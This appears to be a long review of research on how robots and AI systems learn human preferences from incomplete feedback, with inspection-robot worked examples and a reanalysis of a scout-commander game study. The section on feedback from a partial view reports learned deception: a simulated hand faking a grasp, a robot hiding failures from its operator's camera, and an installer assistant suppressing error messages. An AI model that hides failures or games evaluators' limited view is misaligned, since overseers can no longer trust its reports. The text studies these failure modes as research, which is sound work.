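It then looks for the reward function that makes the current state most probable. To use invented numbers, suppose someone who didn't care about vases would have left this one intact in 50% of the possible histories, and someone who did care would have left it intact in 95%. Finding the vase intact then multiplies the odds that Alice cares about it by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9.

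Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds. In one, the robot avoided the vase without being told to. In another, it had no task, but it found two apples in a basket near some trees and began to pick more. In a third, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. One of the two spare batteries was already gone and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted to keep the train going and put in the other battery. Two methods that only penalised change let the train stop when nobody had told the robot to keep it running.

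The algorithm failed when the vase was somewhere Alice would never have walked. The intact vase was then no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it had to consider starting points from which she would have passed the vase. That made the intact vase evidence of her preferences again.

The robot also has to know roughly how long Alice has been there, because two apples in ten minutes suggest that she wants apples, while two in a week suggest that she doesn't much care. Even if the robot correctly infers that she wants apples, it may start picking them when she has asked for something else. The researchers suggest that it could tell her about the conflict and ask what she prefers.

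The damaged building is a harder case because the algorithm needs a model of how the world changes without people, so that it can separate what they did from what would have happened anyway. A propped-up beam probably shows that somebody wanted to keep a corridor open, whereas a pile of bricks shows only that a wall fell. The people who propped up the beam may also have had different priorities from the operator.

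### Learning from rewards that only sometimes appear

A robot that learns by trial and error needs to know how well it did, and that information may also be missing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who rewards a robot and then leaves. The robot no longer receives rewards, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

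A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model for this kind of learning. It specifies the possible situations, the actions, what each action leads to and the reward it earns. The *monitored* version adds a second process that determines whether the robot sees each reward. The robot can sometimes influence this, for example by walking back to a doorway where its radio works.

A robot that counts the rewards it cannot see as zero can learn the wrong behavior. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) shows why, using a simulated robot that earns a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant. Counting rewards as zero while the owners are away makes flooding the plants look harmless and looking after them properly look pointless. Learning only from the moments when somebody is watching can also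 lead to a poor policy.

Exploration also becomes harder. Popular methods are optimistic, which means they treat an unfamiliar action as promising until the robot has tried it often enough to know better. If the reward for an action never appears, trying it again doesn't help. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi et al., 2024) presents an exploration strategy that eventually finds the best policy even if rewards are sometimes hidden. The robot may first have to do something that seems wasteful, such as going to press a button that makes the rewards visible. The strategy is guaranteed to work only if every reward is visible under some circumstances. Kazemipour and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since a supervisor may never be available in the evening.

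Their own method assumes the worst about any reward the robot has never seen. This alone would keep the robot from discovering rewards it could see with some effort, so the method also uses a slowly growing number of practice runs to look for them. It did better than the method from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 simulated tasks and about as well on the other five.

Rare feedback still slows learning. Kazemipour and colleagues proved an upper limit on the robot's learning time, and that limit roughly doubles when the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward is halved. In one test, rewards appeared only 5 per cent of the time even with monitoring on. The robot learned to reach its goal safely, but much more slowly than when rewards always appeared. It needed about 30 per cent fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitoring worked, so telling a robot when its supervisor will be around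 could be worthwhile.

Because the method assumes the worst, the robot will learn to stay out of a corridor where the radio never works, even if the best samples are there. The method also keeps a separate count for every situation and action, which is possible in a small grid but not in a real building.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling get around both problems by training a neural network to predict rewards. The network learns from plants that somebody has watched the robot water, then predicts rewards for plants that nobody monitors. This led to a nearly optimal policy in some tasks that had no guaranteed solution when the robot treated every situation separately. But the prediction can be wrong, so a robot that has learned to water ferns might give a cactus just as much water.

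Their remedy is to train several networks, which tend to disagree about unfamiliar plants. The robot repeatedly samples some of the predictions and improves its policy according to the average of the worst few, so it can be bold with ferns but careful with cacti. The method relies on the networks disagreeing, and they may all make the same mistake if the cactus looks enough like a fern.

The inspection robot can avoid some of this difficulty if it knows *w*. It can time itself and count its samples, so it can calculate that part of its reward with nobody watching, but it can't do this for things it doesn't measure, such as whether a sample is good enough for the laboratory. Suppose the operator needs three usable samples, and during training the laboratory checked each sample immediately. The robot could learn to stop after three good ones. In the building it gets no such results, so it should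 probably collect a few spares. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) gives a small example where the best policy changes in the same way, because a robot can no longer see its actual rewards and has to estimate them.

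## When feedback rests on an incomplete view

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The hand instead learned to stop in front of the object, where it appeared from the camera's angle to be gripping it. OpenAI describes the case in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research as Christiano and colleagues' paper.

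People preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, and training made that behaviour more common, even though nobody had programmed the hand to trick anyone. Collecting more answers from people watching from the same angle wouldn't have helped, because they would all have made the same mistake.

A robot can learn from people's answers only if they can judge what it shows them. The operator outside the damaged building often can't. Without a view of the robot's surroundings, the operator couldn't give it good instructions and may misjudge what it has done.

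### Learning what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a program learns from such feedback. In their model, a person sees part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. This belief gives a probability to each course of events that could explain what they saw. The person then scores the average:

score = sum over everything that might have happened of (probability the person gives it × its true reward)

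When the person compares two clips, these scores replace the true rewards in the usual Boltzmann-rational formula. A standard learning program assumes that the person saw everything, so it credits the score to whatever really happened. With unlimited comparisons, it learns how good each course of events looks, then trains the policy that looks best. (If people did see everything, the same comparisons would lead to the policy that is best.)

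Suppose the inspection robot has to close a leaking valve. Closing it is worth 6 to the operator. A failure is worth −4 if the operator can see it and −5 if they can't, because then nobody will know to send help. The operator's camera shows faults such as a snapped handle but isn't sharp enough to show whether the valve is shut. If the robot works with its back to the camera, the operator can't see faults either.

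When no fault appears, the operator thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the valve is closed and a 0.2 probability that the robot failed out of view. They therefore score the scene 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3.8.

The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the score exceeds the true reward, or zero if it doesn't. For the hidden failure, it is 3.8 − (−5), or 8.8. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the score falls short of the true reward. For the closed valve, it is 6 − 3.8, or 2.2.

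The robot can exploit both errors, by hiding its failures and by proving its successes. If it gives up 1 unit of reward to film the closed valve up close, the true reward falls from 6 to 5, but the operator's score rises from 3.8 to 5.

If the robot manages to close the valve 70 per cent of the time, its policies have these averages:

| What the robot does | True reward | How good it looks | Overestimation | Underestimation |
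|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in view | 3.00 | 1.46 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Works out of view | 2.70 | 3.80 | 2.64 | 1.54 |
| Works in view and films each success | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Works out of view and films each success | 2.00 | 4.64 | 2.64 | 0 |

A person with an incomplete view would rank the best policy last and the worst first. A standard program would therefore choose the worst policy, which is to work out of view, film the successes and not report the failures.

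### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the reference and has a higher average overestimation error. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true reward. In the table, working out of view is deceptive inflation, filming each success in view is overjustification, and the last policy shows both.

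"Deceptive" here means that the policy does well by systematically causing false beliefs, which is also true of the simulated hand. The word doesn't imply that the robot intends anything.

Overjustification leaves the person better informed, but it can take up time needed for other work. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If they spend the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

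Lang and colleagues' main theorem compares a policy that looks best but isn't with one that is best but doesn't look it. The policy that only looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The core of the proof is one line of arithmetic:

how good a policy looks = true reward + average overestimation − average underestimation

If a policy looks better than another despite a lower true reward, it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

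The theorem assumes that the same situation always produces the same view, which rules out a camera that sometimes cuts out. It also assumes that the program has unlimited comparisons, that the robot itself sees everything, and that the person chooses according to the Boltzmann-rational formula. Lang and colleagues consider this last assumption optimistic, since real people's answers are likely to cause problems at least as bad.

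The person's beliefs also have to stay the same whatever policy the robot follows. An operator who knew the last policy in the table would realise that a scene with no film always meant a failure and would score it −5. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between how good the behaviour looks and its true reward disappears if the person knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, but they call this assumption unrealistic.

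An operator's suspicion alone doesn't solve the problem. The robot gains from hiding a failure as long as a scene with no visible fault scores above −4, which is true whenever the operator gives the closed valve a probability above 9 per cent. It gains from filming a success whenever that probability is below 91 per cent, so anywhere between the two it gains from both. As the operator grows more suspicious, the robot gains less from hiding failures but more from filming successes.

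Lang and colleagues' examples involve a software assistant that installs programs for a user who sees only a log. In one, the assistant learns to suppress error messages unless the user is suspicious enough of a quiet log. In another, a successful installation leaves no message, so a quiet log can indicate success. The assistant doesn't attempt the installation if the user is too trusting, and it fills the log with details the user would rather not read if the user is too suspicious. The users in these examples are simulated, but real people can be misled too. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite work by Wen and colleagues in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and code.

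### The same robot from three angles

The angle from which people watch a robot may change which behaviour they prefer, even without any deception. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people compared pairs of paths that a simulated robot took past a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs three times: in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the standing person's position.

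On average, people chose the same path in any two of these views in only 67 to 69 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices. When their choices differed between virtual reality and a video, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths in the video, and these paths sometimes passed closer to the person.

Some of this disagreement may have causes other than the view. De Heuvel and colleagues don't report how often people made the same choice when they saw a pair twice in the same view. Someone who picks their preferred path 81 per cent of the time, whatever the view, would also make the same choice twice about 69 per cent of the time. The tendency towards straighter paths is better evidence that the view matters, although de Heuvel and colleagues didn't test it statistically.

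They then trained a policy on the answers from each view:

| Answers used for training | Closest distance to the person | Path length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 1.33 m | 4.9 m | 9.6 s |
| Video from above | 1.20 m | 4.9 m | 9.7 s |
| Video from the person's position | 1.28 m | 5.4 m | 11.0 s |
| None | 1.25 m | 4.9 m | 9.8 s |

The policy trained on the overhead video passed closer to the person than the one trained without any human answers. Using that video to teach a robot to keep its distance might therefore have made it slightly worse at this. The differences are small, though, and may be partly due to chance in training.

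People found it easier to judge space in virtual reality and felt more confident there. But no one in the study stood next to a real robot, so it is still unclear which answers best match what people would want if they did. De Heuvel and colleagues recommend at least using the same view throughout a dataset. This makes the answers more consistent, but they will be wrong in the same way if the view is misleading.

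### Working backwards from what the person believed

If engineers know what the operator believed when answering, a program can credit the score to those beliefs instead of to what happened. A scene with no visible fault then gives the program one equation:

0.8 × (value of closed valve) + 0.2 × (value of hidden failure) = 3.8

The true values, 6 and −5, solve the equation, but so do 2 and 11, and a robot using the second pair would deliberately fail out of view. Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*, which consists of all the changes to the rewards that cancel out in every belief the person forms. Here, raising the closed valve's value by 1 and lowering the hidden failure's by 4 leaves the score at 3.8, so no answer about this scene can rule out that change.

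Unlike shaping in inverse reinforcement learning, this ambiguity can change the best policy even in the building where the operator gave the feedback.

A different view can remove the ambiguity. Suppose that in another scene the dust is so thick that the operator thinks the valve is as likely to be closed as not, and scores the scene 0.5. This gives a second equation, and only 6 and −5 solve both. The operator didn't see the valve clearly in either scene, but the program could work out the values because it knew the operator's beliefs and they differed between the scenes.

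Lang and Forré developed this into a general condition. They describe a belief by how much of each feature the person thinks was present, because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events in a building. A program can recover the person's true preferences if the true features of each possible sequence of events are a weighted sum of the person's beliefs, with negative weights allowed. In one example, a child's ratings of four stories are enough to work out how much she likes rule-breaking, scary scenes, moral lessons and stories told out of order. If the program already knows how two of those preferences are related, three stories are enough.

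In another of their examples, a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in a piece of code. If none of the other samples contains a flaw the reviewer notices, the reviewer's feedback fits a reward function that favours security flaws just as well as one that penalises them. Adding a sample with a flaw the reviewer does notice resolves this, even though they still miss the original one. So people don't have to understand everything they judge, but they have to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. If a robot's operator never considers a hidden failure, their feedback can't teach the robot how bad that failure would be.

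Lang and colleagues tested the remedy on four versions of their software examples. The standard program found the best policy in none of them, while a program that took the user's beliefs into account found it in three. In the fourth, it still hid error messages because the feedback left the rewards ambiguous. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successes, so they attributed that success to luck. The conditions were very favourable, since the program had exact information about what the simulated user believed and how likely they were to give each answer.

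### When the estimate of a belief is wrong

Nobody will know a real operator's beliefs that precisely. Lang and colleagues proved that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. How small they have to be depends on the case, and the valve case is quite sensitive to such errors.

Suppose the program has already learned, from a scene where the operator saw the valve clearly, that closing it is worth 6. It then uses the score of 3.8 to work out the value of a hidden failure:

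| Belief the program assumes | Inferred value of a hidden failure |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | −1.3 |
| 0.79 | −4.5 |
| 0.80 (correct) | −5.0 |
| 0.90 | −16.0 |

An error of 0.01 does little harm. An error of 0.1 in one direction would lead the robot to conclude that the operator minds a hidden failure less than a visible one, and it would keep hiding failures. In the other direction, the robot would treat a hidden failure as more than three times as bad as it is and might refuse to try the valve where the camera can't see. The estimate is so sensitive because the operator thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, so its value barely affects their score.

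The simplest way to get a better estimate of the operator's belief is probably to ask, "How sure are you that the valve is closed?" This takes more of their time, and people may not be good at giving probabilities, but even a rough answer could show that the assumed belief is far off.

Lang and Forré propose building the model of a person's beliefs from a large AI model, using features from its internal representation of a scene. To simulate the person's beliefs, engineers could tell the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might overlook the same things as the person. These features needn't match the person's own, as long as they can represent every combination of values and feedback that the person's could. But a more flexible model leaves at least as much ambiguity, and often more. Lang and Forré haven't tested the proposal and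 call the simulation of beliefs its most speculative part. An AI model can imitate what people say, but it is unclear whether its internal representation also reflects their blind spots.

A robot can also use people's actions to infer what they have seen. *In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that considers several possible widths for a person's field of view. After each of the person's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the widths that make the action more likely. For example, a driver who merges into an occupied lane probably hasn't seen the other car. A program that assumed the driver could see everything might infer that they don't mind a collision.

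Fu and colleagues used this estimate to decide where a robot should be, not to learn anyone's values. But a robot that learns from feedback would need the same kind of estimate to know what a person saw before they answered. The method relies on rules that Fu and colleagues wrote to model how people act when they see particular things, and it assumes that the width of a person's view stays fixed during an interaction. If the rules are wrong, the robot may make the opposite mistake and treat a deliberate choice as a failure to see.

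Robots also have a limited view of people. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with systems that can't observe a person's beliefs, goals or mood. It argues that a reward model that uses only the current observation can't distinguish situations that look alike but differ in these hidden states. It proposes keeping a running estimate of the hidden state, based on the whole interaction so far. For the inspection robot, that history could include which camera images the operator had received before each answer.

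### Showing the person more

OpenAI added thick white lines to the robot hand's scene, which made it easier for people to judge depth. This approach requires much less knowledge of people's beliefs than working backwards from those beliefs does. The engineers only had to notice that people were misjudging the distance between the hand and the object, which they could do because they had access to the whole simulation. In a real building, they might not find out that a camera angle was misleading until somebody went to look.

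Inspecting a sample of the robot's work can help. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on a full view, which take more effort to collect, with many easier ones based on a partial view. But the program should know which judgements are based on a full view. Suppose an engineer inspects some of the robot's hidden work and gives it the true score, and the program simply averages these scores with the operator's. A hidden failure then looks worse than a visible one only if the engineer inspects at least 89 per cent of hidden failures. If the program instead uses the inspected cases to learn the value of a hidden failure, it may need only a few of them.

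The robot could also explain what happened out of view, as the robot scouts in Yuan, Gao and colleagues' game do for their commander. But the operator's approval would then depend partly on the explanation, so training the robot to win that approval can reward a reassuring report as easily as a well-placed camera. Lang and colleagues leave this problem out of their analysis. They note that it would help if people could question a system about what it knows, but researchers don't yet have a reliable way to make its answers reflect that knowledge.

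Showing people more can help in one task and hurt in another. Fu and colleagues tested their program with 12 people in a cooking game and a driving simulator. In the cooking game, participants completed more than three times as many subtasks when the robot helped where they could see it. In the simulator, they had fewer collisions when the other cars kept out of their view. A designer chooses whether the program favors staying in view or out of view by changing the sign of one number. In the valve example, the setting that helped the drivers would make the robot work where the operator can't see it.

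*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proved that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may do best by limiting what that person observes. It may do this to pass on something only it knows, to find out what the person prefers, or to simplify a choice for someone who makes mistakes. For example, a robot can help its operator choose a usable route by leaving impassable corridors off the map. If the two can communicate freely, the first two reasons no longer apply, but in practice communication takes time and people can misunderstand it.

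Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because people who know the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. An operator who knows the robot removes blocked corridors from the map can infer that the missing ones are blocked. An operator who doesn't know this may think the missing corridors don't exist, and a program that learns from that operator's choices could then mistake the belief for a preference.

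## An experiment with robot scouts and a remote commander

In the Scout Exploration Game, one person plays a commander who stays at base while three robot scouts cross unmapped ground that may contain bombs. The commander can't steer the scouts but can accept or reject their proposals, and the scouts have to infer from these answers what the commander wants. Yuan and colleagues built the game for their 2022 study, in which they also argue against relying on large datasets. The commander is in much the same position as the operator outside the damaged building. The commander can't see the ground directly, and the robots start with no data about the commander's priorities and get only a few answers.

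### The map and the four goals

The scouts look for a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the upper left. A tile may hold a device, and the tile's contents stay hidden until a scout gets close enough to detect them. On the way, the scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting gold bricks. The features measure the team's final progress on each goal. The score is the usual weighted sum of these features, with four value weights that add up to 1.

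Before the game starts, the commander receives one of seven sets of weights, which appear on the screen as percentages. Four of the sets have one dominant goal, two have a pair of equally important goals, and one gives weight to everything except the gold. The scouts don't know which set the commander has and start with a weight of 0.25 for each of the four goals.

Planning a good route is hard. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts' moves could play out in about 10^126 ways, compared with 10^123 for a game of chess. Learning the weights is a much smaller problem, because only three of the four weights can vary independently.

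### One round of the game

At the start of each round, the scouts observe the tiles around them and update their shared estimate of the map. A planning program then uses this estimate to fill in the uncertain parts of the map at random several times, and simulates how each candidate plan would turn out. It averages the results for each plan, multiplies them by the current weights and picks the plan with the best score. Yuan and colleagues put the number of possible plans for three scouts at 400³, or 64 million. That is too many to check, so the program compares a smaller set built with rules of thumb.

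Each scout proposes its part of the plan, which appears as a path on the commander's map. The commander accepts or rejects each of the three paths, and the program updates its weights. If the commander accepts a path, the scout follows it as far as unexpected obstacles allow. If the commander rejects it, the scout makes a new plan with the updated weights and sets off without asking again.

### From a yes or no to new weights

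The program assumes that the commander considers each proposal separately and is more likely to accept one that improves the team's score:

probability of accepting = exp(β × score with the proposal) ÷ (exp(β × score with it) + exp(β × score without it))

The program calculates the score with the proposal by adding up the features of all the candidate team plans that include it and multiplying the totals by the weights. It calculates the score without the proposal in the same way, using the plans that leave it out. The calculation uses the same S-shaped curve as the inspection robot's.

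After the commander has answered, the program changes the weights in the direction that would have made the answers more probable:

new weights = old weights + α × β × sum over the three proposals of (features the commander chose − features the program expected)

Here α sets the size of the step. The chosen features are those of the plans that include the proposal if the commander accepts it, or of the plans that leave it out if the commander rejects it. The expected features are the average of these two sets of features, weighted by the probability the program had assigned to each answer. Finally, the program adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they still add up to 1.

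Suppose a scout proposes a detour to a suspicious device. Compared with leaving the detour out, it loses 2 units of time saved, gains 3 units of investigation and 1 of exploration, and makes no difference to the gold. At equal weights, the detour is worth 0.25 × (−2 + 3 + 1), or 0.5. With a β of 1, the program expects the commander to accept with a probability of 0.62. If α is 0.1 and this is the only proposal, the weights change like this:

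| | Time | Suspicious devices | Exploration | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| If the commander accepts | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| If the commander rejects | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The refusal changes the weights more than the acceptance does because the program had calculated that acceptance was more likely. If it had given acceptance a probability of 1, an acceptance wouldn't have changed the weights at all. The weight on gold also changes, although the detour has nothing to do with gold, because the four weights have to add up to 1.

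The scouts also use the teacher-aware rule described earlier, which considers the replies the commander didn't choose. With three proposals there are eight possible replies, and the program calculates how each would have changed the weights. Judging which reply would have been most helpful requires the true weights, so the program substitutes its own estimate, already updated with the reply it received. As a result, the commander's reply always looks the most helpful, and the extra step mostly amplifies what the program had already learned from the literal answer. All the participants played with the same learning program, so the experiment doesn't show whether this step helped.

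### Why the scouts propose their best plan

Because informative proposals can make robots seem unreliable, Yuan and colleagues had the scouts always propose the plan that looks best under the current weights. These proposals also show the commander which goals the scouts are prioritizing. If all three paths ignore the suspicious devices, a commander who cares about the devices can see the mistake and correct it.

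The reasoning is plausible, but no group in the experiment received more informative proposals, so it is unclear how much learning the scouts gave up. Yuan and colleagues write that information gain cannot be applied to interaction between people and robots, which seems too strong. Participants in the studies by Bıyık and colleagues found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer than those of an older method, although they were comparing a robot's movements rather than commanding a team.

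### Three groups of commanders

The experiment compared three ways of presenting the proposals. One group of commanders saw only the paths and a plain sentence such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory." A second group also saw a brief explanation of each path's strengths, such as that it was in the top 1 per cent of the paths considered when ranked by time saved. The third group saw the brief explanation and a fuller one that added what the scout would give up, such as exploration and gold, and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

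The program built these explanations from sentence templates. After each round, participants rated how satisfied they were, and the program used the ratings to choose the next templates. It also shortened messages when it repeated them.

The participants were students at two campuses of the University of California who played in a web browser for course credit. They had to pass a test on the rules before playing. During the game, they regularly used sliders to show what weights they thought the scouts were using. They also regularly answered questions about how confident they were in the scouts and whether the scouts' actions would do harm. The scouts didn't learn from any of these answers.

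Of the 167 students who passed the test, Yuan and colleagues excluded 19 who failed attention checks during the game and another 13 whose results were outliers. This left 135 students, 45 in each group.

### How well the scouts learned

Yuan and colleagues used *Kendall's rank correlation* to compare the order of the four goals in the scouts' estimate with their order in the commander's true weights. The measure is calculated from pairs of goals, and four goals make six pairs. If no goals tie, it is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

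| Group | Rank correlation | Roughly, pairs in the right order | Average rounds | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% | 15.4 | 20.8 |
| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 70% | 16.4 | 22.5 |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 75% | 16.2 | 32.3 |

(The percentages ignore ties, which some of the seven missions contain.)

The scouts' estimates improved in all three groups, but without explanations they ended up only a little better than chance, which would put half the pairs of goals in the right order. Yuan and colleagues write that the scouts in every group correctly ranked at least 60 per cent of the goals' importance within the first quarter of the game. This seems to describe the same result as a correlation of 0.2, although it sounds more impressive.

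A quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds or twelve yes-or-no answers, the groups already differed clearly and the estimates had settled. The remaining 36 or so answers apparently added little. This may be a side effect of proposing the best plan. Once the weights are roughly right, the commander accepts most proposals, and answers that match the program's predictions hardly change the weights. Any remaining errors may then go undetected.

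In principle, the scouts could have done much better with twelve answers. Four goals can be ordered in 24 ways, so identifying the right order takes 4.6 bits, and twelve perfect answers can provide up to 12 bits. A program that knew the list of seven missions could have identified the right mission from three perfect answers, if it could find proposals that split the list evenly. The scouts, however, had to search among all possible weights.

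Rank correlation is also a rather crude measure of what the scouts had learned. Suppose the true weights are 0.70, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. If the scouts estimate 0.70, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, their priorities are almost exactly right and they would probably choose much the same routes, but the correlation is 0. If they estimate 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the correlation is 1, although they have missed that one goal matters far more than the others. So a correlation of 0.5 is far from full agreement about the order, but it doesn't measure how good the scouts' routes were.

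### Why explanations improved the answers

All three groups used the same learning program, so the scouts probably learned more with explanations because the commanders gave better answers. A commander who sees only a blue line has to work out where it leads, what the scout may find there and which goals that would serve. With a brief explanation, the commander can skip most of these steps. If the scout says that the path is especially good for saving time, the commander only has to check how much of the mission's weight is on time.

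Full explanations helped the commanders understand the scouts but didn't clearly help the scouts learn. In the second half of the game, commanders who saw full explanations estimated the scouts' current weights more accurately than either of the other groups. By the end of the game, those who saw brief explanations did better than those who saw only proposals. Commanders who saw only proposals didn't come to understand the scouts any better, even after watching them for about 15 rounds.

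Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why this better understanding didn't lead to better answers. The commanders may already have had too much to think about, with three scouts and a changing map, or the eight possible replies may have left them little room to use what they knew. If the second reason is right, the commanders needed a way to tell the scouts, for example, that they gave gold too much weight. The full explanations also made the game about ten minutes longer than the brief ones did, which is a lot of an operator's time for no clear gain in what the robots learn.

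*Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* criticises the usual approach to learning from feedback for assuming that people perfectly understand where a robot's behaviour departs from what they want. The results from the proposals-only group support that criticism, because these commanders had their own priorities on the screen and still couldn't work out the scouts' priorities from how the scouts behaved.

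A robot's explanations can improve feedback only if they are accurate. In the game, they came directly from the planning program. If the planner misjudged a path, the commander would probably approve it for the wrong reason, and the program would learn from that approval. Choosing explanation templates by how well they satisfy people poses a similar but smaller risk, since the most satisfying explanation isn't always the most informative.

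### No effect on trust

Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the groups, even though the scouts that explained themselves learned more and their commanders understood them better. They point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. Participants therefore had little reason to distrust any of them, whatever their priorities. The games were also short, and the researchers think that trust depends on robots' social skills as well as their performance.

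This is weak evidence about trust in a real robot, which might be lost. But the commanders who saw no explanations trusted their scouts about as much as the others did, although their scouts had learned much less. This suggests that asking people how much they trust a robot is a poor way to find out whether it has learned what they want.

### What the scouts already knew

The scouts received fewer than 50 yes-or-no answers per game on average, which supports the claim that a robot can learn something about a person's values without a large dataset. But Yuan and colleagues had already given the scouts the four features that mattered, a way to measure them and the fact that the score was a weighted sum. They had also supplied a planner and the rules of the game, so the scouts could accurately simulate the consequences of a path. A real inspection robot would have to get much of this from somewhere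 else, and for skills such as climbing over rubble that probably means training data or simulation.

The commanders' task was also easier than a real operator's. They could see the weights as percentages, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, and their priorities stayed the same throughout the game. The experiment therefore didn't test the stronger half of the argument against datasets, that priorities can change during a task. Since the estimates had settled after a quarter of the game, it would be useful to change the mission halfway through and measure how quickly the scouts recover.

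The commander's limited view was also a fairly mild handicap, because the scouts shared their map as they uncovered it, and the commander usually knew about as much of the ground as they did. An operator who doesn't know that a stairwell has collapsed may reject a good detour, and the program would infer the wrong reason. It can't allow for this gap in knowledge, because it assumes the commander judges a proposal by the same expected results the planner calculated.

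The experiment compared ways of explaining proposals, not ways of learning values. None of its robots had learned from recordings of earlier commanders, so the results can't show that elicitation works better than a dataset. No scouts kept their equal weights throughout, so the results also can't show how much the learning improved the routes. Yuan and colleagues leave the effect on task performance for future work.

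Another reason for caution is that the researchers excluded people whose results were unusually far from the rest at any point in the game. They removed four people from the proposals-only group, two from the group with brief explanations and seven from the group with full ones. Removing extreme results makes each group look more uniform, which makes the differences between groups seem more certain than they are. The advantage of having some explanation is large enough that it would probably remain if those people were included. The advantage of full over brief explanations for the commanders' understanding is less certain, because its p-values were roughly between 0.02 and 0.03.

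### When sharing a person's values raises trust

Zilong Zheng, one of the scouts' designers, has since worked on household robots that use language models. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of everyday activities in which such a robot has to respect a person's preferences and the physical limits of the situation. The robot should also apply what it learns about those preferences to later tasks.

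Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, measured trust and team performance, and let people follow their own priorities. Students played a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. A drone reports how likely a threat is at the next site, and a program recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds, but a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. The reward has two features, health and time, with weights that add up to 1, so the program has to learn only one weight, as in the inspection robot example. Here, though, the person makes the final decision.

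The program also has to estimate the person's trust. It assumes that people sometimes follow a recommendation simply because they trust it, and otherwise choose for themselves according to the Boltzmann-rational model:

probability of following = trust + (1 − trust) × probability of choosing the same action anyway

This formula implies that agreement from a trusting person reveals little about their values. Suppose one kind of person would choose the recommended action on their own with a probability of 0.77, another kind would do so with a probability of 0.23, and both kinds are equally common. If neither trusts the program, a person who follows the recommendation is 3.3 times as likely to be the first kind as the second. With a trust of 0.9, the probabilities of following it are 0.98 and 0.92, so following it makes the first kind only 1.06 times as likely. A refusal makes the second kind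 3.3 times as likely at either level of trust. Agreement may also reveal little about the values of a commander who trusts the scouts and accepts their proposals without much thought.

Each student completed three missions, each with a different version of the program. One version didn't learn the person's weights. Another learned them, but used them only to predict the person's trust and behaviour. The third learned them and used them in place of its own weights when it made recommendations. In the first experiment, with 30 people, learning started from an estimate based on data from earlier participants. In the second, with 24 people, it started with every possible weight treated as equally likely.

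| Starting estimate | What the program did | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier participants | Didn't learn | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| Earlier participants | Learned, kept its own weights | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| Earlier participants | Adopted the person's weights | 0.72 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
| None | Didn't learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
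| None | Learned, kept its own weights | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| None | Adopted the person's weights | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

Team performance combines the health and time left at the end, weighted by the preferences that each person stated before the mission.

When the program had no good starting estimate, adopting the person's weights raised trust considerably. People also followed more of its recommendations, felt less frustrated and thought they were performing better. When the program started with the estimate from earlier participants, adopting the person's weights brought none of these benefits. People even said they were less willing to rely on the program that adapted to them than on the one that didn't learn. The researchers think this may be because the adapting program was less predictable.

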